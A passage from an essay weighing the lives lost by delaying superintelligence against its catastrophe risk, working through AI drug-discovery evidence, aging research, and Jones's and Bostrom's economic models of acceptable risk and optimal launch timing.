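| 4 | 60% | 45% | 9.3 million |
| 5 and later | 60% | 60% | none |
| Total | | | 37.2 million |

The total is 60 percent of one year's deaths. Each year, the late path prevents the share of deaths that the on-time path prevented a year before, so the intermediate steps cancel in the sum of the yearly differences and only the final level remains. In general, if D people die each year without the treatments, P is the share of those deaths that AI eventually prevents, and the delay lasts L years, the long-run number of extra deaths is D × P × L. A slower rollout spreads these deaths over more years but does not change their number.

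"Prevented" here means postponed. A man whom a new drug saves from a heart attack at 78 may die of cancer at 81. Ashwin and colleagues find that eliminating every disease in their aging-related group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, taking it to just over 90, but partial cures would achieve disproportionately less. By 2050, eliminating the whole group would bring 5.9 times the health gain of cutting it by a quarter, more than the four times that simple proportion suggests. Each cure brings a larger health gain once the others exist, because more people live long enough to need it.

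The speed of the rollout matters much more if only people alive today count. Suppose the treatments arrive 25 years after the launch. The UN projects that almost two billion people will die over the next 25 years. Roughly 1.8 billion of them are alive now, more than a fifth of today's population, and the rest are children and young adults not yet born. Those 1.8 billion miss the cures whether the launch is early or late, but a launch still exposes them to the risk of catastrophe. Under presentism, their deaths reduce the total gain from superintelligence, because the benefits to people born in the meantime don't count, as they would if everyone counted equally.

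A year of delay would lead to more deaths among people alive today if the treatments were due decades from now, because these people are getting older and more of them will die each year for decades. The UN expects 93 million deaths in 2051, the great majority among people already born. If treatments that prevent 60 percent of deaths would otherwise arrive then, a one-year delay would result in roughly 50 million deaths among today's people, compared with 37 million if the treatments were due now. Most of those who died because of the delay would be people now in middle age, since today's 85-year-olds would be dead on either schedule.

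### Estimates for one year and ten years

For a one-year delay, 62 million is a good enough estimate of deaths among people alive today. For a ten-year delay, the earlier figure of 620 million is too low because it assumes a constant death rate. The UN projects about 696 million deaths from 2027 to 2036, but many of the young children in that total will be born after 2026. Excluding 4.7 million under-five deaths a year leaves about 650 million.

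The three cases below assume that treatments follow soon after the launch. They are meant to cover the range of views a reasonable person might hold, and are not forecasts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths eventually prevented | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Years gained per death prevented | 10 | 30 | 1,400 |
| One-year delay: deaths | 12 million | 37 million | 56 million |
| One-year delay: life-years | 0.12 billion | 1.1 billion | 78 billion |
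| Ten-year delay: deaths | 130 million | 390 million | 585 million |
| Ten-year delay: life-years | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 820 billion |

In the low case, AI brings better treatments for several leading causes of death, but people still age, and those the treatments save soon get another disease. The middle case uses the GBD average of 30 lost years per death, which roughly fits a world where medicine overcomes most diseases of old age but doesn't stop aging. In the high case, everyone keeps Bostrom's young-adult death rate of 0.07 percent a year for life, so people live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

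From the low estimate to the high one, the number of deaths rises less than fivefold, while the number of life-years lost rises more than six hundredfold. Nearly all of the increase in life-years comes from different assumptions about whether medicine can stop or reverse aging. Someone who doubts that it can should still think a year's delay would result in millions of deaths, but should not accept calculations that count 1,400 lost years for each death.

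Even the low case could be too high for some delays. A pause on superintelligence might not stop work on narrower medical AI, and human researchers would find some of the same treatments later. The calculation should include only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and these other efforts would not.

### Which parts of medicine AI speeds up

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI fits 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. He argues that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many very capable AI scientists could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as fast. He doesn't predict a speedup of a hundred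 or a thousand times, because cells and animals can only grow so fast and clinical trials take time.

The early stages of drug design have already become faster. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to pick a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that target. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Testing took much longer, and it was more than four years after the company had its candidate that Xu and colleagues (2025) reported on a 12-week trial with 71 patients in *Nature Medicine*. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

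Other results are mixed. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported success in two large late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with heavy use of computer modeling and machine learning. Earlier that year Recursion, a company known for AI-driven drug discovery, dropped its lead drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

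Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent had passed, close to the historical average, though only a handful of drugs had got that far. If the pattern holds, AI has so far been better at making safe molecules with drug-like properties than at working out which change in the body would cure a disease. A superintelligence might be very good at both, but the record of drugs discovered by much weaker systems can't settle whether it would be.

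Large improvements in single steps of drug discovery have failed to make the whole process more productive before, which is a reason for caution. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and screen compounds many times faster and the cost of sequencing DNA fell sharply, which suggests that these steps were not the bottleneck.

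Human trials could delay a cure even after AI discovers it. The trade group BIO calculated in 2021 that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval in the United States, and that only about 8 percent of drugs that started trials succeeded. If AI found a cure for aging on the day it launched and trials then took ten years, about 650 million people alive today would die before doctors could prescribe the cure.

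Trials can go much faster when the need is urgent and the effect is large. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. The process took eleven months rather than ten years partly because the vaccine worked so well that its benefit showed up quickly.

Amodei similarly argues that many trials are long and large because the drugs in them barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A true rejuvenation treatment would not have this problem, at least in the very old. People aged 85 in rich countries have close to a one-in-ten chance of dying within a year. In a trial that gave 2,000 of them the treatment and 2,000 a placebo, about 200 people in the placebo group would die in the first year. If the treatment halved the death rate,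 the difference would be clear by the end of that year. Showing that the same treatment was safe for healthy 40-year-olds over several decades would take far longer, no matter how intelligent its designer was.

Intelligence speeds up reading the literature, choosing targets, designing molecules and analyzing data. It can shorten trials by producing drugs with larger effects, and avoid some trials by predicting failures. It does much less to speed up tumor growth, patient recruitment or the wait to see who is still alive after five years. Medicine also depends on other industries. No amount of medical research money in 1925 would have produced an MRI scanner, which needs superconducting magnets and a supply of liquid helium to cool them. A superintelligence that could also run factories and build robots might speed up those industries too, but that would require transforming the economy as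 well as science.

Getting treatments to people is the last step, and the existing record is poor. Many of the 10.3 million people who die each year of infections, childbirth and malnutrition have conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Even for the diseases of old age, where one lives makes a large difference. *Measuring population ageing*, an analysis of GBD data for 2017, worked out the age at which people in each country carry the same burden of age-related disease as an average 65-year-old worldwide. The countries with the highest and lowest such ages were 30 years apart. Since people in all countries share essentially the same biology of aging, much of that gap must come from living conditions and health care, and closing it would not take a single new discovery. (Who would get AI's treatments first is a separate question of fairness.)

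### Whether medicine can reverse aging

Bostrom describes therapies that restore old and sick people to "full youthful vigor", which would require more than curing individual diseases. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that people without aging-related diseases would still live only to about 90 on average, because an old body remains vulnerable to infections and other causes of death. They also warn that grouping diseases by age does not show that a single biological process underlies them, or that anyone could change such a process.

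Kuruc and Manley argue that aging can be changed. They explain that growth follows instructions in the DNA, while senescence is damage that builds up slightly faster than cells can repair it. Many people instead imagine a single program that first builds the body and then winds it down. The rate at which damage builds up varies greatly between species. Naked mole rats stay healthy about ten times longer than most other rodents, and Greenland sharks live for hundreds of years. A population of opossums that lived with fewer predators evolved slower aging within a few thousand years. In the laboratory, the drug rapamycin has lengthened the healthy life of mice by about 25 percent.

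This is good evidence that no law of biology fixes the human rate of aging. It is weaker evidence that a drug could change that rate much in adults, because the mole rat's advantage evolved over millions of years and operates from conception. Kuruc and Manley acknowledge that human repair mechanisms are already far better than those of mice, and that the research is too new to show how hard it would be to find treatments.

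Experts on aging are divided about how well they understand it. In a 2020 survey cited by Kuruc and Manley, fewer than half of the specialists moderately or strongly agreed that the field understands aging's basic mechanisms relatively well, though a slim majority agreed at least slightly. About as many thought it should be possible to intervene in aging even without a consensus on what it is. Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the places where people live longest. They concluded that, unless medicine can markedly slow aging, no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100. Advocates of acceleration can accept these findings and argue that superintelligence would supply the missing breakthrough, but they can't predict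 that breakthrough by extrapolating from existing trends.

There is some evidence that aging can be reversed as well as slowed. Lu and colleagues (2020) restored some vision in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves, using three genes that help turn adult cells back toward an embryonic state. Treating one tissue in a mouse is much easier than treating a whole human body, and pushing cells too far back can cause tumors.

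Who loses from a delay depends on whether a treatment slows aging or reverses it. A drug that slowed aging by a quarter from the day a person started taking it would stretch their remaining life by a third. An 85-year-old with six years left would gain two, and a 40-year-old with 42 years left would gain 14. Hardly anyone who dies during a one-year delay would have lived much longer with the drug. But everyone who lives through the delay ages a full year instead of nine months, and so dies about four months sooner than they otherwise would have. Across 8.2 billion people, that is a loss of about 2.7 billion life-years, more than in the middle case of the table, which counts only the people who die during the delay.

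With full rejuvenation, the loss instead falls mainly on people who die during the delay. Someone who dies a month before the treatment arrives may lose centuries of life. Survivors lose almost none, because the treatment can repair the year's damage afterward.

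## Lost income and quality of life during a delay

People who live through a delay also lose something, because they spend longer in a poorer and less healthy world. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by how good it is, give a rough measure of this loss. A year at today's quality counts here as one QALY. If a successful launch would make everyone's life 10 percent better, today's 8.2 billion people would lose about 0.8 billion QALYs from a one-year delay. If it would make life twice as good, they would lose 8.2 billion, several times the middle estimate of 1.1 billion life-years lost by people who die during the year.

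Economists understand higher income better than any other part of a better life. An extra $10,000 could transform life for a family living on $5,000 a year but would barely matter to one living on $500,000. So the value of an AI boom to people alive today depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

### How much risk higher income could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built two models of this tradeoff. In the simpler one, AI raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a fixed risk of human extinction. People choose how long to use it.

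The answer depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and being dead counts as zero. γ (gamma) sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū. Jones chooses ū to match American estimates of the value of life. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at about $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption.

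Suppose the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction per year of use, a figure Jones made up for illustration. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk. People should eventually stop because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. At the start, a 1 percent risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year. Once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the growth is no longer worth the risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is as bad as losing 12 percent of a year's consumption from the start, so nobody should run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

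In the other model, people face a single extinction risk when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
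|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little because utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2, and with the average American's consumption today set at 1, the utility function is 7 − 1/c. Life today has a utility of 6, compared with 6.9 at ten times the consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth would make the average American's life only one-sixth better. An average American whose consumption would otherwise never change should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. The figure in the table is half that, because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway.

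These results carry over to a person-affecting view fairly easily. Jones also counts people born later, but they affect the result only through the discount rate, so the same numbers apply if only people alive today count and they discount the future by 1 percent a year. However, a 1 percent death rate implies an average of 100 more years of life, which is too many. With 40 years left, the figure for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises from 7.1 to 9.1 percent, because people have less time to get rich through ordinary growth.

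The estimates above compare adopting AI with never adopting it, and people lose much less from a delay. If 10 percent growth starts a year late, an average American with 40 years left to live loses income over those years worth about seven weeks of life at today's quality with γ = 2, or about six months with logarithmic utility. If lost income were the only harm from delay, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut catastrophe risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points with γ = 2, or about one point with logarithmic utility. If safety research removes a tenth of a 5 percent risk each year, the first year of delay cuts the risk by half a point.

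### Why longer life changes the answer

With γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's well-being. When people discount the future by 1 percent a year, cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent makes the rest of life worth a third more, which justifies a 25 percent risk of losing everything. Even if growth stayed at 2 percent, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent, so faster growth accounts for only about three of the 29 percentage points.

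For anyone who thinks γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk therefore rests almost entirely on AI's medical benefits. If AI would make people rich without greatly extending their lives, someone with this view should refuse any risk above a few percent.

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, give reasons to think γ is about 2. Studies of saving, asset prices and labor supply all point to roughly that value. A γ of about 2 also helps explain why health care rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. Someone with two cars gains little from a third, but would gain a lot from another year of life. As a society gets richer, it should therefore spend a growing share of its income on staying alive. In most of their simulations, the best share for the United States to spend on health exceeds 30 percent by 2050.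 With nearly logarithmic utility, the best share falls over time, whereas actual shares have risen in almost every rich country.

Within the United States, however, a person's health spending rises much less than in proportion to income. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices and hides the effect of income, which is plausible but unproven. Their main model also assumes that each extra year of life is worth as much as the last. That is open to dispute, but the rising share of income spent on health does not depend on it. If Hall and Jones are right, economic growth should make people value AI's medical benefits more and be less willing to risk their lives for its other products.

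But the average American is not representative of most people alive today. With γ = 2 and the American value of ū, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. A fairer calculation would start from how poor people value their own lives. Someone who values a year of life at three times their yearly consumption, instead of six, should accept a risk of up to 12.5 percent for infinite consumption. So poor people may have good reason to accept more risk for higher income, provided that the income reaches them and AI does not simply take their jobs.

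### Quality of life in Bostrom's model

Bostrom accounts for quality of life by giving each year a weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The ratio q₁/q₀ covers income, health, relationships and everything else that makes life good. In his main example the ratio is 2, which he describes in an appendix as a "small" difference.

For a healthy person in a rich country, a ratio of 2 is substantial. Unlimited wealth would raise the ratio only to about 1.17 with γ = 2, and with logarithmic utility, doubling well-being would take about 400 times today's average American consumption. Better health would do more for the old. Hall and Jones use survey-based weights of 0.94 for a year of life at age 20, 0.73 at 65 and 0.62 at 85, so giving an 85-year-old the health of a 20-year-old would make each year about 1.5 times as good. They estimate that an 85-year-old would give up 87 percent of consumption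 for this. For a healthy young American, a ratio of 2 assumes that superintelligence would improve life in ways that nobody has yet measured, which may well be possible.

If the only options are to launch now or never, quality of life greatly affects how much risk is acceptable. Even with no gain in life expectancy, a life twice as good would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, and a life ten times as good would justify up to 90 percent. Quality of life matters less when people can also launch later. The next table shows the highest risk at which launching immediately is still best, calculated with Bostrom's formula and assuming that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

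| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 34.3% |

Without discounting, quality of life makes almost no difference. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch extends life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so the years before the launch are already a tiny part of what people stand to gain. With discounting, quality of life matters at first, but its effect then levels off.

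The acceptable risk levels off because, once the future is good enough, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching it. Suppose the risk is 34.3 percent, so that a launch succeeds 65.7 percent of the time. Another year of safety research then raises the chance of success by about 5.5 percent in relative terms. But 2.5 percent of people die during the year, on Bostrom's assumption of 40 years of remaining life, and discounting reduces the value of the future by 3 percent, so the gain and the losses cancel out. The limit is (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where m₀ is the death rate before launch, ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Because the limit does not depend on the quality of the future, waiting is better whenever the risk is above it, even if the future would be a million times better than the present.

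Discounting can therefore favor either a later or an earlier launch. Impatient people should be more cautious if life after the launch would be longer but no better, because most of the benefit would be centuries away. But they should launch sooner if life would also be much better, because they want the improvement to start soon.

### Spending on safety for people alive today

Extra income adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich, so they also lose little by spending on safety. With γ = 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption for ten years would be as bad for an average American as losing about six days of life at today's quality. A one-year delay would be as bad as losing about seven weeks through lost income alone, and some people would also die during the delay.

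*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

His baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction, which people face once, in ten years' time. (In a survey he cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.) Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if people care only about themselves, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

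Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The weakest part of the calculation is how well spending works, since nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove. Even so, Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Gilson 2026). One percent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year.

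Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the standard methods of American regulators. They propose a ten-year program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that they estimate would cost under $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million per life, discounted at 7 percent a year for a decade, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

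The 0.1-point reduction is the authors' judgment and covers all three dangers, so it does not show what AI safety spending would achieve by itself. But AI safety makes up at most $10 billion of the cost. At the same values, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

Safety spending can shorten the best delay or lengthen it. Suppose it doubles the rate of safety progress, so that research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk each year instead of 10. In Bostrom's model, with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best delay falls from about 11 years to just under 8 if the starting risk is 80 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, however, it becomes best to wait about a year and a half instead of launching immediately, because each month of waiting now removes more risk.

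More time can also partly replace spending. In Jones's spending model, if the danger is 20 years away instead of 10, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 to 10.2 percent of GDP a year. The model treats the date as fixed, but he noted in the earlier paper that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the earlier model, and after a 2025 correction to the code, the results showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

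Shulman and Thornley are more wary of delay. Their program funds research and preparation, and they warn that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people alive today of cures. Someone who wants AI sooner for the sake of those people can support nearly all of the program.

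## The extinction risk that longer life could outweigh

Jones considered an AI that halves the death rate. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cut it by about 97 percent, so in his simplest model, launching immediately raises life expectancy at any catastrophe risk below 97 percent. That model compares launching now only with never launching, not with launching later.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

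Without superintelligence, people alive today live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. (The true average is probably a few years higher, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, but this hardly affects the result.)

If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, who mostly die of accidents and other external causes. That rate is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year, and Bostrom's choice of 0.07 percent gives the average of 1,400 more years. About 7 percent of people would still die in the first century, and half within about 970 years.

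If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a catastrophe risk of x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, while never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

This limit is the break-even risk, at which launching and not launching give people alive today the same expected benefit.

The general version uses death rates and the quality weights q₀ and q₁. If m₀ is the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, the average remaining life is 1/m₀ years in the first case and 1/m₁ in the second. Launching is better if

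x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

When quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk equals the fraction by which the death rate falls. Here the rate falls from one person in 40 each year to one in 1,400, so the break-even risk is 97.1 percent.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because aging itself continues. Average remaining life then rises from 40 to 60 years, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or one third. Ashwin and colleagues expect about the same gain, 17.4 years, from eliminating all aging-related diseases.

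| Quality of life after launch | Break-even risk, 1,400 years | Break-even risk, 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Even the lowest figure in the table is the risk of playing Russian roulette with two bullets in the six chambers.

### Why a higher average may not be worth the gamble

Suppose launching carries a 96 percent risk that everyone dies immediately. It would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56, so someone who cared only about the average would launch.

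Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk of extinction. When a reader took the model to mean that such a risk was acceptable, he replied that this wording could be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises under the given assumptions. It ignores the possibility that extra years become less valuable, as well as how gains and losses are spread among people. For example, it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom is partly to blame for the misreading, since the paper's heading for these break-even figures is "Acceptable AI-risk".

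A gamble that offers a longer life on average is better only if every year is worth the same, so that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. He imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining life and tails kills them immediately. For someone with 40 years left, the average is 40 years whether they flip or not, and one bonus year for heads would raise the average from flipping above 40. Bostrom thinks few people would accept the plain flip, and that people might refuse even with the bonus year or an extra $10,000.

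To allow for this, he gives a remaining life of x years the value

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

This has the same form as Jones's utility function, but here γ measures how quickly extra years of life, rather than extra consumption, lose value, so the two numbers are not comparable. When γ is 0, all years count equally. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, a value from health economics. Compared with a γ of 0, this lowers the break-even risk from 97.1 to 92.8 percent for a 1,400-year life, and from 33 to 26 percent for a 60-year life.

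The change is small because a γ of 0.26 describes someone quite willing to take risks. This person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. They would also accept the coin flip if heads gave them a little over 102 years instead of 80. Many people would surely refuse both offers, so they are more cautious than Bostrom's main setting assumes.

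### From ordinary lifespans to 1,400 years

*A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, is one of the studies Bostrom relies on. It surveyed two groups of people in Spain. The first group, of 977 people, imagined spending ten years in a given state of health and then dying. For each state they considered better than death, they named the shorter time in full health that would be just as good. The second group, of 300 people, answered similar questions about lives that combined these states with periods of full health.

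The researchers then tested which formula best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's. A power curve, the type Bostrom uses, clearly did better than a straight line or an exponential curve. The best fit corresponds to a γ of 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range. At that value, the break-even risk for a 1,400-year life would be about 90 percent.

These respondents compared lives of known length, so their answers show how quickly extra years lose value but not how strongly people dislike a chance of dying today. The estimate may also be too cautious. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the exponent can partly reflect impatience, so Bostrom may count impatience twice when he adds a separate discount rate.

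A bigger problem is that 1,400 years is 140 times as long as the period the first group imagined. Curves that give similar values for ordinary lifespans can give very different values for very long ones. As a life gets longer, its value rises without limit on a power curve with γ below 1 but levels off on an exponential curve. The next table fits both curves to the highest risk of immediate death that a person with 40 years left would accept to have 80 years instead. It treats all lifespans as fixed lengths.

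| Highest risk accepted for 80 years | Break-even risk for 1,400 years, power curve | Break-even risk for 1,400 years, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (γ = 0.26) | 92.8% | 67.0% |
| 25% | 77.1% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The power-curve figures are high because going from 40 years to 1,400 takes slightly more than five doublings, and each doubling justifies the same proportional cut in the chance of survival. Someone who would accept a 10 percent risk for one doubling should therefore accept 42 percent for 1,400 years. On the exponential curve, the first doubling provides most of the possible gain in value, so the same person should accept only 11 percent, even for a life that never ended. Answers to the Spanish survey fit the power curve better, but they concern periods of around ten years and cannot show whether life keeps gaining value for centuries.

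Bostrom's surgery analogy gives some reason to doubt that a power curve describes people's attitudes to risk. On a power curve, only the ratio between the years a person could gain and the years they have left matters. A heart patient with six months left who could live another 17.5 years faces the same ratio, 35 to 1, as a healthy person with 40 years left who could live another 1,400. The patient might sensibly accept a 50 percent risk of dying in surgery. The healthy person would be risking 40 good years rather than six bad months, and could reasonably refuse the same odds. If people grow more cautious as they have more to lose, an exponential curve describes them better.

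However, people who hear about a doubled lifespan may picture extra decades of frailty, and they might accept much more risk for centuries of youth. Existing surveys are not enough to settle the matter.

### Discounting and the dispute over 1,400

Discounting reduces the value of a longer life far more than Bostrom's γ does. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and a year five centuries from now counts for almost nothing. When people face a death rate m and discount at a rate ρ, their remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years at today's value. With ρ at 3 percent, an average of 40 more years is worth 18.2 years, and an average of 1,400 is worth 32.6. A life 35 times as long is worth only 1.8 times as much, which lowers the break-even risk to 44 percent.

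| Yearly discount rate | Value of 40 years | Value of 1,400 years | Break-even risk, 1,400 years | Break-even risk, endless life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32.4% | 33.3% |

Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and produced the result. One said that Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion years, and that the model would then favor immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but said it only illustrated that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very dangerous, which some opponents of AI had denied. He added that his later models include discounting and the declining value of extra years, and that even with billion-year lifespans they do not favor immediate launch in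 every ordinary case.

The last column of the table supports him. At a 3 percent discount rate, an endless life raises the break-even risk by only about one percentage point. The increase is this small only because of discounting. With a γ of 0.26 and no discounting, a billion-year life would raise the break-even risk above 99.999 percent. Anyone who thinks a happy year is worth the same whenever it comes therefore cannot use this defense.

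The critics are closer to being right about the assumption behind the number. With no discounting and all years counted equally, the break-even risk is 33 percent if people gain a cure that gives them 60 more years, 80 percent for 200 years and 90 percent for 400. The 97 percent therefore depends mostly on whether medicine defeats aging at all, and little on how long people live afterward. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, or even let people upload their minds and keep backup copies. But the model also assumes that every launch that doesn't kill everyone brings the cure immediately. If such a launch had only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the break-even risk would be 77 percent, and with a 1 percent chance it would be 25 percent.

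In one version of the paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version he posted to an online forum, he writes only that this "becomes plausible", which is more fitting because the conclusion depends on a medical forecast.

Häggström points out that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately even at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens when future years are not discounted and safety research makes no progress, so waiting gains nothing. With a 3 percent discount rate and still no progress, the paper recommends never launching if the risk is 50 percent.

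In the modest case, someone expects superintelligence to add only 20 years of life at today's quality. If they discount at 3 percent and have a γ of 0.26, their break-even risk is about 11 percent, compared with 33 percent in the simple model. If they also expect life to become twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 47 percent.

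## How long to wait while AI becomes safer

Break-even risks come from comparing launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay want a temporary one, in the hope that safety research will make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore models a range of launch dates to find the one that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. That date depends mainly on how fast research lowers the risk and how fast people die while they wait. Nobody knows how fast research will lower the risk. The death rate is well known, but the model uses a figure more than three times the measured rate.

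### The waiting rule

In the model, the catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so that after t years it is P = p₀ × e^(−rt). If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. As before, m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. If the launch comes after t years, a person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

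E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second part is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1/m₁, the 1,400 years they then have ahead of them.

The best date is the point at which a little more waiting stops helping. For each extra year, a person lives one more ordinary year before facing the gamble. The chance of a successful launch also rises by about rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years. Against this, a fraction m₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of 1/m₁ more years. The gains and the loss balance when

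1 + rP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Solving for P gives the threshold:

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People alive today do best if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to P*. If the risk is already lower, an immediate launch is best for them. Otherwise the wait is ln(p₀/P*)/r years.

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death at 2.5 percent before advanced AI (m₀) and 0.07 percent after it (m₁). If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk falls to 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. It takes eight months to fall to that level from 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent.

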